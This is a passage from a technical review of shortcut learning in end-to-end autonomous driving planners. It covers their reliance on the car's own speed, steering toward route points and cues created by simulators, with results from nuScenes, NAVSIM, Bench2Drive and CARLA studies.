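The formula requires knowing $Z$, so the method substitutes the typical patterns for it. The paper acknowledges that this is an approximation and does not prove that the planner has found the true causes. A common pattern can also be a legitimate reason to act, and the grouping cannot separate such patterns from spurious ones.

Most of the evidence is open-loop. On nuScenes, the remedy reduced the average path error of the small version of VAD from 0.74 to 0.54 meters and its collision rate from 0.44 to 0.11 percent. When the researchers added strong noise to the queries for other road users, the baseline's collision rate rose to 1.87 percent and CausalVAD's to 0.38 percent. Noise damages useful and misleading information alike, so this test measures general stability. In an attention map of one cut-in scene, the baseline's attention is concentrated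 on the ego vehicle's past path and CausalVAD's on the car cutting in. The NAVSIM score rose from 80.5 to 87.2.

Only the Bench2Drive results are closed-loop. There, CausalVAD raised the driving score from 42.73 to 49.83 and the share of successful routes from 14.18 to 19.42 percent. DriveMoE, another planner in the same comparison, completed 48.64 percent of routes. When the ego vehicle's reported speed was set to zero, success fell to 4.54 percent for CausalVAD and 2.27 percent for the baseline. The improvement in ordinary driving may come from better object detection rather than less reliance on shortcuts, because CausalVAD also raised the network's average detection precision on nuScenes from 27.4 to 30.5 percent.

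## Planning from the car's own speed with little use of the cameras

CausalVAD and its baseline both succeeded on fewer than half as many routes when they received a false speed of zero. Other camera-based planners also depend heavily on ego status, which is data about the car's own motion, such as its speed. The usual open-loop test on nuScenes did not reveal this dependence, because a planner could do well on it with ego status alone. Researchers discovered this flaw in the test by using blind baselines, which receive no current camera images.

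### Two planners without cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presented AD-MLP, a small network that plans three seconds of driving without camera or lidar data. Its 21 inputs are the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and the navigation command. Two layers of 512 units turn these into six future positions and headings. The network has about 283,000 weights.

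The main score on nuScenes is displacement error, the average distance between the planned and recorded positions one, two and three seconds ahead. AD-MLP's error was 0.29 meters. Zhai and colleagues compared this with published errors for camera-based planners, including 0.37 meters for VAD-Base (the larger version of VAD) and 1.03 meters for UniAD, which combines detection, motion prediction and planning in one network.

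With only the past path as input, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 meters. Adding acceleration lowered it to 0.49, velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The command helps partly because researchers derive it from the recorded path that the planner is meant to predict. They label a frame "turn left" if the recorded car moves more than 2 meters to the left over the next three seconds.

AD-MLP's planned paths collided slightly more often than VAD-Base's, at 0.19 percent compared with 0.14 percent. Zhai and colleagues note that the difference amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was also too coarse for such small differences, since it counted about 2 percent of the real drives as collisions although the car had hit nothing.

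Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path given to AD-MLP came from a human driver, not from the planner. They removed this input and called the resulting model Ego-MLP. They also found that the public versions of UniAD and VAD received ego status in the encoder that turns camera images into an overhead representation of the scene, which earlier comparisons had overlooked. Removing ego status from the encoder barely affected object detection but made planning much worse.

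The table shows their results, computed with the same implementation of the metrics for every planner. The last column, a metric they added, gives the percentage of planned paths that cross the edge of the road.

| Planner | Where ego status enters | Displacement error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed, no cameras | Only input | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
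| Ego-MLP, no cameras | Only input | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Scene encoder | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | Scene encoder and planning part | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD-Base | Nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD-Base | Scene encoder | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD-Base | Scene encoder and planning part | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

UniAD and VAD came close to Ego-MLP on the two usual metrics only when their planning modules also received ego status. Without it, both had a larger displacement error than a car that continued straight ahead. In the last column, Ego-MLP, which plans without cameras, left the road more often than any version of UniAD, so seeing the road did help in a way that the two usual metrics did not measure.

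### Why extrapolation is hard to beat

Most of the driving in nuScenes is straight ahead. On a straight road, a planner that knows the speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ can predict the distance covered after $t$ seconds as

$$s(t) = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

The prediction fails when the driver reacts to something, but such moments are rare. If a driver at constant speed begins to brake at 1 meter per second squared, the extrapolated position is wrong by 0.5, 2 and 4.5 meters after one, two and three seconds, or 2.3 meters on average. If this happens in one frame out of 20, it adds only 0.12 meters to the overall error.

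A planner without a speed reading, by contrast, makes a small error in nearly every frame. Even with perfect scene understanding, a speed error of 1 kilometer per hour produces an average displacement error of 0.56 meters, more than Ego-MLP's 0.35. Part of the gap between planners with and without ego status therefore comes from the precision of their speed information, not from their scene understanding.

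Displacement error can even get worse when perception improves. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner without ego status, then added a task that taught it to recognize the road map. Road-edge crossings fell from 4.26 to 2.60 percent, and collisions in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 percent. But displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 meters, so a developer who selected planners by that score would have rejected the version with the map task. The average rose because only 13 percent of the test samples were turns, and the worse results on straight stretches dominated it.

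*TAD-E2E* (2025), which presents a newer driving dataset, links overfitting in recent planning research to nuScenes' uneven coverage of driving paths, and confirms that vehicle state alone gives good results on nuScenes. Simulated data can have a similar imbalance. *TaCarla* (Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues, 2026) reports that going straight and following the route are overrepresented in nuScenes, in Bench2Drive's training data and in its own CARLA dataset.

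### Blank images and false speeds

AD-MLP and Ego-MLP score well on nuScenes without camera images, but this does not show that VAD or UniAD ignores its cameras, because two planners can reach the same score from different inputs. Showing that would require changing the camera images given to VAD or UniAD and measuring how much the planned trajectory changes.

Li and colleagues tested a trained VAD-Base model whose planner received ego status. They either degraded or blanked all its camera images, or left the images unchanged and altered the reported speed.

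| Change to VAD-Base's input | Displacement error (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Simulated snow in the images | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 |

With blank images, VAD's object detection failed completely, but its displacement error rose by only 9 centimeters. Collisions increased more noticeably, with the share of plans that hit something within three seconds rising from 0.67 to 1.21 percent, or from about 34 to about 62 of the 5,119 test samples. VAD was therefore making some use of its cameras.

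False speeds had a far larger effect. Setting the speed to zero caused about twice the error of halving it, as if the planned distance were roughly proportional to the reported speed. These errors alone are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a planner that uses speed properly will also go wrong when the reading is false. However, the plan followed the false reading even though the images still showed how fast the surroundings were moving. Together with the blank-image test, this is good evidence that VAD mostly extrapolated from ego status on these scenes.

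As a control, Li and colleagues also blanked the images for a version of VAD trained without ego status. Its displacement error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 meters and its collision rate from 1.09 to 7.63 percent. The same design can thus learn to plan from images, but depends on them much less when ego status is available.

Even so, the control's average rate of road-edge crossings did not change, because the blinded planner tended to go straight on, which is safe on a straight road. In turns, the rate roughly doubled, from 9 to 18 percent. (The paper's table appears to have the labels for turns and straight driving swapped, since only this reading agrees with its text and overall averages.)

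Li and colleagues also examined the overhead scene features in their own simple planner. Without ego status, these features were most active ahead of the car, while with ego status they were most active close around the car and often behind it. The researchers speculate that the planner no longer needed to extract information from the images. The feature maps fit that explanation, but unlike the test with blank images, they do not measure how much the planned path depends on the camera images.

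### AD-MLP in closed loop

Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP an "impractical toy" that could not drive in the real world. Closed-loop tests on the *Bench2Drive* benchmark (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this, as AD-MLP succeeded on none of the 220 routes. Its driving score on the benchmark's leaderboard is 18.05, compared with 42.35 for VAD and 40.73 for a small version of UniAD.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that these routes are only about 150 meters long, with one safety-critical scenario each, and that the planners were trained in the same environments used for testing.

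AD-MLP also failed on DriveE2E, with a success rate of 1 percent and a driving score of 29.01. Unlike on nuScenes, it did poorly in the open-loop test, with the largest displacement error of the planners that Yu and colleagues compared. They attribute this difference to more varied driving in DriveE2E. The blind baseline's good score on nuScenes therefore depended on the recordings as well as on the open-loop method.

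### Driving from memories of past trips

A planner that receives only ego status lacks two kinds of information, the layout of the road and the current traffic. Its failure on a harder benchmark does not reveal which of the two it needed. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, separated them at the engineering company Bosch. They started from DrivoR, a camera-based planner that proposes several paths and scores them, and replaced its current images with memories:

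1. Run DrivoR's image encoder over the training drives. Store the resulting features for each frame, along with the car's position and heading.
2. During the test, find up to ten stored frames from within 20 meters of the car's current position, with at most one from each earlier drive.
3. Add information about where each memory was recorded relative to the car, and compress the memory to an eighth of its size.
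4. Give the memories to DrivoR's planning part in place of the current images, together with ego status.

Löwens and colleagues then trained the planning part further on these memories. On NAVSIM, most memories came from several weeks before or after the test scene, so they could show the lanes and crosswalks, and perhaps how busy a place tends to be, but not where other cars were at the time or whether the light was red.

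All three planners in the table receive ego status. The NAVSIM columns give each version's overall score.

| Scene information | NAVSIMv1 | NAVSIMv2 | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 30.5 |
| Memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 9.5 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 2.4 |

A simpler ego-status network scored 66.4 on NAVSIMv1. Removing easy scenes made NAVSIM hard for such networks, but most of what they lacked was information about the road. Memories raised the score for staying on the drivable area from 85.6 to 98.5, almost matching the 98.9 that DrivoR reached with cameras. Replacing the memories with a detailed map gave an overall score of 86.6, and a single memory was enough to reach 89.8.

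More surprisingly, the planner seldom hit other cars even though it could not see them, scoring 98.3 for avoiding collisions, compared with 99.0 with cameras. Löwens and colleagues give two reasons. First, the planner drove cautiously where traffic was likely to be dense, so it made somewhat less progress. Second, ego status showed what the human driver had begun to do. In most of the scenes they examined in which the planner stopped at a red light or crosswalk, the car was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to keep braking for the four seconds that NAVSIM evaluates.

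Bench2Drive provides no such hint because every scenario starts with the car standing still. The planner's actions also affect its later driving for much longer. Replacing camera images with memories lowered DrivoR's driving score by 43 percent there, compared with 3 percent on NAVSIMv1. Among the larger groups of routes, the score fell most in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, from 64.5 to 28.2. The planner with memories still completed 21 routes without a violation, including all five in which a car merges onto a highway, which it could handle by always slowing down before the merge.

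A longer closed-loop test is not enough by itself. On HUGSIM, a simulator built from real scenes, drives lasted up to 56 seconds, but the planner with memories scored 32.2 and the one with cameras 36.4. Löwens and colleagues suggest that HUGSIM's mostly straight routes were too simple. They also ran 21 tests with artificially added road users in another simulator, RealEngine. The score was 53.8 with cameras, 28.1 with memories and 39.2 with neither. In this small sample, the planner that remembered the road but could not see other road users did worse than the one with no scene information.

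These results are evidence about the benchmarks. Löwens and colleagues trained a separate planner for each kind of input, so the score of 91.1 does not show that the camera-based DrivoR ignores traffic. DrivoR's large advantage on Bench2Drive suggests that it doesn't. But NAVSIMv1 could hardly have exposed a planner that ignored traffic, since the scores of the planner that could see traffic and the one that could not differed by only 2.6 points.

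### Why planners still need ego status

Removing ego status would close off the shortcut, but the planner needs to know the car's speed. A car that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 10 meters to stop from 36 kilometers per hour and 22.5 meters from 54. If a pedestrian steps out 15 meters ahead, the right plan depends on how fast the car is going. The plan also has to start at the car's actual speed. Otherwise, the controller has to brake or accelerate sharply to follow it, or depart from it.

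Li and colleagues argue that ego status can determine a planner's results on nuScenes, which makes it hard to compare planners that use it with planners that don't. They state that they do not oppose using it.

Cheng and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off when they developed PlanTF on nuPlan. PlanTF receives a map and a list of nearby road users instead of camera images, so a shortcut here means making little use of the map and the traffic. They varied the information the planner received about its own car and tested it on 280 scenarios, scored out of 100.

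| Information about the ego vehicle | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Current position and heading | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| The same plus speed, acceleration and steering | 88.55 | 83.19 | 74.79 |
| The same plus dropout in training | 87.07 | 86.48 | 80.59 |

The planner with past motion had the best open-loop score and by far the worst closed-loop scores. Cheng and colleagues connect this result with the copycat problem. A planner with no information about its own motion also drove better than one that knew its current speed, acceleration and steering angle. The extra information could mislead the planner. When the researchers raised the reported steering angle from 0.15 to 0.5 radians during a left turn, the planned path left the road.

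### Hiding ego status during training

PlanTF addresses this problem with the dropout in the last row of the table. The network encodes speed, acceleration and steering separately, and each is dropped at random during training with a probability of 75 percent. If the drops are independent, all three are missing in 42 percent of examples. The planner then has to rely on its other inputs, as with the past-motion dropout of Bansal and colleagues. It still learns to use ego status when available, and it receives all inputs at test time.

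Dropout improved both closed-loop scores and made the plan less sensitive to the reported steering angle. With replayed traffic, the score rose with the dropout rate, from 81.7 at 25 percent to 83.7 at 50 percent and 86.5 at 75 percent. The two lower rates did little better than no dropout, if at all.

In closed loop, dropout scored only about a point higher than leaving the motion data out altogether. On a harder set of scenarios, it beat the planner with only position and heading by 72.7 to 68.4 in replayed traffic but lost by 63.1 to 61.7 in reactive traffic. The clearest benefit was in open loop, where dropout scored 6 points higher on the ordinary scenarios. Cheng and colleagues regard the planner without motion data as fundamentally ambiguous, because the same scene can call for different paths at different speeds.

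### Separating the scene from ego status

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this shortcut to the design of planners such as VAD, which mix ego status into the scene representation before planning begins. The paper's planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. The scene branch builds its overhead representation from the cameras without ego status, detects road users and map elements, and forms a planning decision from them. The ego branch includes ego status and skips explicit detection. Another module combines the two decisions, starting from a summary of the scene branch's features so the current scene can influence how much weight each decision receives.

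After the split, the scene branch does not receive the distance the car has moved between frames, so it may blur moving objects. To counter this, Tang and colleagues train it to imitate some features of the ego branch, mainly around other road users. They also train the planner to predict a consistent map along its planned path and the recorded one. With the split alone, the displacement error on nuScenes rose from 0.57 to 0.62 meters, while collisions fell from 0.22 to 0.15 percent. The complete planner had an error of 0.47 meters and a collision rate of 0.12 percent. In turns, its error was 0.63 meters, compared with 0.91 for VAD.

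To test reliance on ego status, they gave both planners false speeds. The table shows the effect of a reported speed of zero.

| Test | VAD, true speed | VAD, zero speed | AdaptiveAD, true speed | AdaptiveAD, zero speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes displacement error (m) | 0.61 | 5.54 | 0.47 | 4.08 |
| NAVSIM score | 81.2 | 51.5 | 86.4 | 61.4 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 44.35 | 14.63 | 49.47 | 19.91 |
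| Bench2Drive success (%) | 16.91 | 3.45 | 19.23 | 5.82 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveAD is markedly more resilient than VAD. It performed better in every test, but it also performed better with the correct speed. On nuScenes, the false speed multiplied AdaptiveAD's error by 8.7 and VAD's by 9.1. On Bench2Drive, both planners lost almost 30 points of driving score. AdaptiveAD's advantage was clearer with a reported speed of 100 meters per second, which raised the nuScenes error to 14.93 meters for VAD and 5.06 for AdaptiveAD. At that reported speed, neither planner successfully completed any Bench2Drive route. AdaptiveAD seems to depend less on reported speed than VAD does, but still heavily.

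Some ego status may also leak back into the scene branch when it learns to imitate the ego branch. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the effect negligible, because the imitation mostly concerns other road users and any leaked information could reach the plan only indirectly. They base this on the design rather than on a measurement. A probe could test whether the car's speed can be recovered from the scene branch's features, and blank camera images would show how much the final plan depends on that branch.

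## Steering toward route points instead of along the road

A planner needs navigation input to know which way to turn at a junction, and this input can also become a shortcut. Many CARLA planners receive it as target points, which are positions along the route in the center of the lane. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that networks given target points learn to steer straight at the next one, which often made the cars drive better.

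In the tests, the target points were about 30 meters apart on average and at most 50. The expert is a program that follows a much denser path along the same route, so the target points do not cause its steering, but the route determines both. Because the expert always drives through the target points, the next point is a good guide to its path. This is one of several fixed habits of programmed experts that create cues.

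### Near points and far points

Suppose a car has drifted 1 meter to the right of the lane center, and the next target point is 10 meters ahead. Driving straight toward that point takes the car about 6 degrees to the left and back to the center. The camera view there resembles the expert's again, so the car's steering errors do not build up.

On a bend, the same habit can be harmful. If the target point is a distance $L$ farther along a bend of radius $r$, a straight line to it departs from the lane center by up to

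$$d = r\left(1 - \cos\frac{L}{2r}\right)$$

On a curve with a radius of 100 meters, a car that steers straight toward a route point departs from the curve by up to 12 centimeters if the point is 10 meters away and 1.1 meters if it is 30 meters away. In a tight turn with a radius of 15 meters, steering toward a point 23 meters away takes the car 4.2 meters off the curve, which is more than the width of a typical lane. Where traffic keeps to the right, cutting a left turn this way puts the car in the oncoming lane, and cutting a right turn takes it off the road.

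Jaeger and colleagues found examples of both in Chitta and colleagues' planner, TransFuser, and in TCP, a camera-only planner. At night, in a town not used in training, the two planners planned paths that tilted toward the target point, and they drove into the opposing lane. In a right turn with the target point far beyond the bend, their paths left the road.

### Target points compared with commands

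The leading CARLA planners of the time had learned from fixed recordings, without the shifted camera views that developers often add to teach recovery. They still completed most of the distance on routes of about 1.5 kilometers, where their steering errors should have compounded. To find out why, Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with commands such as "turn right", which do not indicate where the lane center is. They also trained the command version with shifted and rotated camera views. Each result averages three trained networks on 16 routes in two towns withheld from training.

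| Navigation input | Shifted views | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | No | 32 | 56 | 0.86 |
| Commands | Yes | 35 | 54 | 0.99 |
| Target points | No | 39 | 84 | 0.00 |

A route deviation means taking a wrong turn or straying more than 30 meters from the lane. AIM, a simpler camera-only planner, showed the same pattern. Target points raised its route completion from 50 to 86 percent and cut its route deviations from 0.96 per kilometer to zero.

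These comparisons do not show how the target points helped. A point beyond a junction marks the correct exit more precisely than a command does, so the cars might just have taken fewer wrong turns. Jaeger and colleagues therefore forced cars out of their lanes and checked where the planned paths led. The paths of TransFuser and another planner, LAV, pointed at the nearest target point, even though the situation was unlike the training data. TransFuser and TCP drove back to the lane from the sidewalk when they had target points, while TransFuser with commands got stuck.

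The forced departures are only a few staged scenes, but together with the route results they are good evidence of steering toward route points. A stricter test would keep the scene fixed, move only the target point sideways, and measure how far the planned path shifts with it.

Jaeger and colleagues also examined attention in a version of the network that receives the target point as a separate token. This token received 25 percent of the attention, 16.5 times what it would have received if attention were divided equally among the tokens. This is consistent with the network steering toward the target point, but it does not show how the point affected the path. They report that their final model steered to the same side as the target point 92 percent of the time. The expert did so 93 percent of the time, so this figure does not show whether the model aims at the points or follows the road.

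### An accurate map beside a wrong path

TransFuser learns to draw an overhead map of the road as an extra training task. In one of the night scenes, this map was quite accurate, so the network's features contained the shape of the road, but its planned path still led into the opposing lane. Similarly, some newer models describe a hazard in words but do not brake for it.

Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the problem came from how scene features are passed to the planner. TransFuser averages these features over the whole overhead grid, which discards most of the information about where things are, while the planner receives the target point as exact coordinates. The researchers replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder that receives each of the grid's 64 cells separately, along with its position.

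They then added shifted and rotated views to the training data. While the expert drove, a second camera recorded the scene from up to 1 meter to either side, turned by up to 5 degrees. The network trained on this view half of the time, with the correct path still running along the lane center, so it could learn to return to the lane by looking at the road.

| Version with target points | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Collisions with static objects per km |
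|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged features | 39 | 84 | 1.04 |
| Transformer decoder | 43 | 93 | 0.55 |
| Transformer decoder and shifted views | 49 | 90 | 0.10 |

In these tests, static objects such as poles stood only outside the lanes, so hitting one meant the car had left its lane. The collision rates are stronger evidence than the driving scores, which varied by 6 to 9 points between training runs. In a separate test in towns the networks had trained on, the same two changes raised the driving score more clearly, from 40 to 57 and then to 66.

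With some further changes, this planner became TransFuser++, which still had other weaknesses. Its combined score for driving and success fell by 16.5 percent when Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) altered familiar CARLA scenarios in *Fail2Drive*, for instance by replacing pedestrians with animals.

### How a shortcut can raise a closed-loop score

The copycat and inertia problems show up in closed-loop tests because they make cars drive badly. Steering toward target points, by contrast, raised TransFuser's route completion from 56 to 84 percent. A developer who looked only at this result could easily have concluded that the network understood the road better.

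The benefit depends on how accurately the target points are placed. CARLA places them exactly in the lane center, but on a real road their accuracy would depend on the map and on the car's estimate of its own position. A car that steers toward a misplaced point will veer away from the lane center. Even in CARLA, target points did not improve every score. AIM's driving score was 27 with commands and 26 with target points, presumably because the car traveled farther with target points and so had more opportunities to commit infractions.

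The default controller in the Bench2Drive benchmark can take the same shortcut. It converts the planned path into steering, but steers toward the target point instead if that requires a smaller angle or if the tracking error is large. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that in some scenarios the controller overrode the planner's steering in this way in more than half of the frames.

They turned the override off and ran two planners on ten development routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A car with no sensor input that drove at a constant 5 meters per second and steered only toward target points scored 48.6. Ten routes are a small sample. UniAD still scored 37.6 on all 220 routes after this correction and another to the spacing of the target points. Even so, when a planner uses the default controller, part of its Bench2Drive score may come from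 target points that its network hardly uses.

### Why better scene features were not enough

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) started from TFv5, a later version of TransFuser++. TFv5 already had the transformer decoder but still relied too heavily on target points. When the point was in the next lane, the car steered sharply toward it and ignored traffic and obstacles. When the point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke down completely. Both failures occurred even in clear weather and light traffic.

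Nguyen and colleagues blame two features of the design. The first is that the target point entered the network too late. A six-layer decoder combined the scene information, and then a much smaller recurrent network refined the path, starting from the target point. The recurrent network had little capacity to weigh the point against the scene. It also affected only the steering, so a car that had left its route could turn sharply toward the point at an unsuitable speed.

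The other is that a single point gives too little information about the route. It does not show when to change lanes, for example, so the network can easily learn to head straight for the point instead. Adding a second point had not helped in earlier work, though. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) used newer CARLA routes, where target points can be 200 meters apart. Its planner scored 82 with the next two points and 85 with only one.

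Nguyen and colleagues removed the recurrent stage and gave the decoder the target point alongside the scene features. They then supplied the previous, current and next points, but the extra points made little difference at first. *Supplementary Material for LEAD* explains that the simulator moved on to a new current point as soon as the car came within 7.5 meters of the old one, so the next point was usually too far ahead to be useful. Reducing this distance to 3 meters during training gave the network more examples in which the next point was close.

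The table shows driving scores after each change, starting with a change to the expert. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometers each, far longer than Bench2Drive's.

| Planner | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5 | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| With an expert limited to what the network can sense | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| And the target point alongside the scene features | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| And three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

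The last gain on Longest6 v2 is within the variation between training runs. Most kinds of infraction became rarer with these changes, but route deviations increased when the planner relied less on the target points. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the car no longer steered back toward a target point after leaving its route, a recovery that the shortcut had made possible.

### Experts who see more than the network

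On the long routes, the largest single gain in the table came from changing the expert. The original expert, a program called PDM-Lite, receives the exact position and speed of nearby road users, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. If it brakes for that pedestrian, the recording pairs the braking with images that do not show the pedestrian. The network can then reduce its loss only by relying on another cue that predicts the braking. Shao and colleagues studied hidden causes of this kind.

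Zimmerlin and colleagues had already changed how the expert driver, PDM-Lite, reacts to pedestrians. It used to slow down early, when a pedestrian was still barely visible, and they made it brake later and more sharply, with the pedestrian in clear view. Networks trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert itself hit them at the same rate as before.

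Nguyen and colleagues applied the idea more widely in their new expert, LEAD. It ignores road users and traffic lights outside the cameras' view, and it stops for a moving pedestrian once enough pixels of the person are visible. It slows down in rain and at night. In turns across oncoming traffic, it treats other vehicles as twice as long, wide and high as they are, because the network's estimates of their speed are less precise than the simulator's values.

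When the same network was trained on the same amount of data from each expert, it scored 34.1 on Longest6 v2 with LEAD's recordings and 22.5 with the other expert's. Both experts scored 73 on that benchmark themselves, so LEAD was easier to imitate, not better at driving. The comparison does not show which cues the network had learned to use in place of the causes it could not see. Some of the gain may also come from LEAD's more cautious style, which leaves a network more room for error.

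For the final model, Nguyen and colleagues also recorded scenes meant to reduce the network's reliance on lead vehicles. In the standard CARLA data, the car usually stops at red lights behind other vehicles, so they lengthened the red phases and removed the vehicles in front. Because they report the effect of this change only together with other additions to the dataset, it is unclear whether the network relied less on lead vehicles as a result.

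### How far the improvements went

The final planner, TFv6, also uses radar, a larger dataset and a retuned controller. It scored 95 on Bench2Drive and succeeded on 87 percent of the routes. On Longest6 v2 it scored 62, compared with 23 for TFv5. About half of that improvement came from the changes to the expert and the target points. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues later ran the released model on Bench2Drive and got 94.5.

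TFv6 does not need a creep rule to get moving again. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off this rule and two other hand-written aids, TFv6 scored 94.4 on Bench2Drive and stayed at 62 on Longest6 v2.

Unfamiliar streets remain much harder. On 12-kilometer routes in a town withheld from training, TFv6 had a distance-adjusted driving score of 4.0, compared with 2.1 for TFv5 and 58.5 for the expert, PDM-Lite. Including that town in the training data raised TFv6's score to only 14.7.

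Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the network and its expert largely to the limits of behavior cloning, and suggest training in closed loop with DAgger or reinforcement learning. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in CARLA to correct the paths of a planner first trained by imitation. The planner's score on Longest6 v2 rose from 18.4 to 39.9, and it went from failing every route to succeeding on a quarter of them.

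## Cues created by simulators and programmed expert drivers

Many CARLA planners learn from PDM-Lite, a program that drives through simulated scenes built from a limited set of objects and layouts. The program handles a given situation the same way every time, and the layouts recur, so a network can predict the program's actions from details that would vary with human drivers and real streets. Target points are one such detail, and researchers have found several others by editing scenes.

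### A top-scoring planner with editable input

Gerstenecker and colleagues presented PlanT 2.0 in November 2025. Its driving score on Bench2Drive was 92.4, the highest of the learned planners they compared, while its expert, PDM-Lite, scored 97.0. On Longest6 v2, PlanT 2.0 scored 74.7, slightly above its expert's 73. PlanT 2.0 achieved these excellent closed-loop results despite the shortcuts described below.

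PlanT 2.0 takes as input a list of nearby objects, with the class, position, size, heading and speed of each. Researchers can therefore move a parked car by changing a few numbers, whereas making the same change for a camera-based planner would require consistent edits to its images and any lidar data. PlanT 2.0 also receives a small road map, the speed limit and the next 20 meters of its route, but not its own current speed. It outputs a path for steering and eight positions over the next two seconds for speed control.

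Gerstenecker and colleagues studied where the planner failed on long routes, then edited individual scenes and compared the plans. Most of their evidence comes from these edits to single frames.

A version of the planner trained without the road map scored 93.3 on Bench2Drive, which is no worse than the full planner given the variation between training runs. This suggests that the benchmark requires little understanding of the road. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the result to CARLA's lack of variety. The route points probably helped too, since they show where the lane goes.

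### Traffic cones as a signal to change lanes

In CARLA's standard construction scenario, a large warning sign and cones block the lane, and the expert drives around them. Gerstenecker and colleagues edited such a scene in three ways.

| Edit | Correct plan | PlanT 2.0's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Move the construction site to the opposite lane | Stay in the lane | Swerve |
| Move it to the right of the ego vehicle's lane | Stay in the lane | Swerve |
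| Remove the cones and leave the sign in the lane | Drive around the sign | Drive straight at the sign |

The planner reacted to cones wherever they stood and ignored the sign. This happened because construction sites were the only source of static objects in the planner's training input, and the expert always responded to them by changing lanes. The presence of cones therefore predicted the maneuver as accurately as their position did. The sign would have been an equally good cue, because it always appeared with the cones.

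The same researchers later confirmed the finding in closed loop with Fail2Drive (Gerstenecker et al.), a benchmark that pairs each familiar CARLA route with an altered copy that has the same location and traffic. When the cones were removed, PlanT 2.0's combined score for driving and success fell from 100 to 0. The model also made a wide detour around a mailbox on the center line that it could have passed without leaving its lane. The benchmark's 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of change, so the result for any one change comes from a handful of routes at most.

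### A turned car as a sign of a clear road

To pass an obstacle on a two-way road, a car has to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues took four such scenes in which oncoming cars made it unsafe to pass, and rotated only the ego vehicle. The planner kept the car waiting when it pointed straight ahead, but when it was turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving despite the oncoming cars.

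PDM-Lite waits until the road is clear before it starts to turn out to pass, and the dataset contains only successful drives. The expert therefore keeps driving in every frame where the car is clearly turned toward the other lane. A network can match the expert in those frames by going whenever the car is turned, without checking for oncoming traffic.

On the road, the cue can reinforce a mistake. If the planner pulls out too early, its new heading raises the planned speed further, much as a low speed reading keeps a stalled car stopped. In these tests, the car had turned but was still behind the obstacle, so it could have waited. A driver already halfway into the opposite lane may be right to finish the maneuver quickly.

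Training had already included scenes with the ego vehicle slightly shifted and rotated. Gerstenecker and colleagues say this weakened the shortcut but did not remove it at larger angles, though they give no figures for a planner trained without those scenes.

### Braking for a parked car before it moves

In another CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. PlanT 2.0 sometimes brakes before the car has moved and then hits it. Gerstenecker and colleagues explain the collision as the result of an interaction between the planner and the simulator:

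1. The planner learns to predict the expert's positions two seconds ahead. Some training frames therefore pair a car that is still parked with a plan to brake.
2. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario, so the network can recognize it and predict the braking in advance.
3. When the planner drives, it brakes early. CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to decide when the parked car should pull out, so the early braking delays the event.
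4. The ego vehicle ends up closer to the still-parked car than the expert ever was. The planner has no example of such a late cut-in and accelerates.

They tested this by moving the ego vehicle toward the parked car in one recorded scene. At distances above 6 meters, the planned speed fell as the gap shrank. Below 6 meters, the planned speed was 36 kilometers per hour, even though the parked car had not moved and the ego vehicle might already have been standing still.

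The sudden acceleration is clearly a fault, but the early braking is harder to judge because a careful driver might also slow down for a car that seems about to pull out. The test also does not show which part of the scene the network recognizes. Rearranging the other parked cars while leaving that car in place would help identify it.

### One way to change lanes

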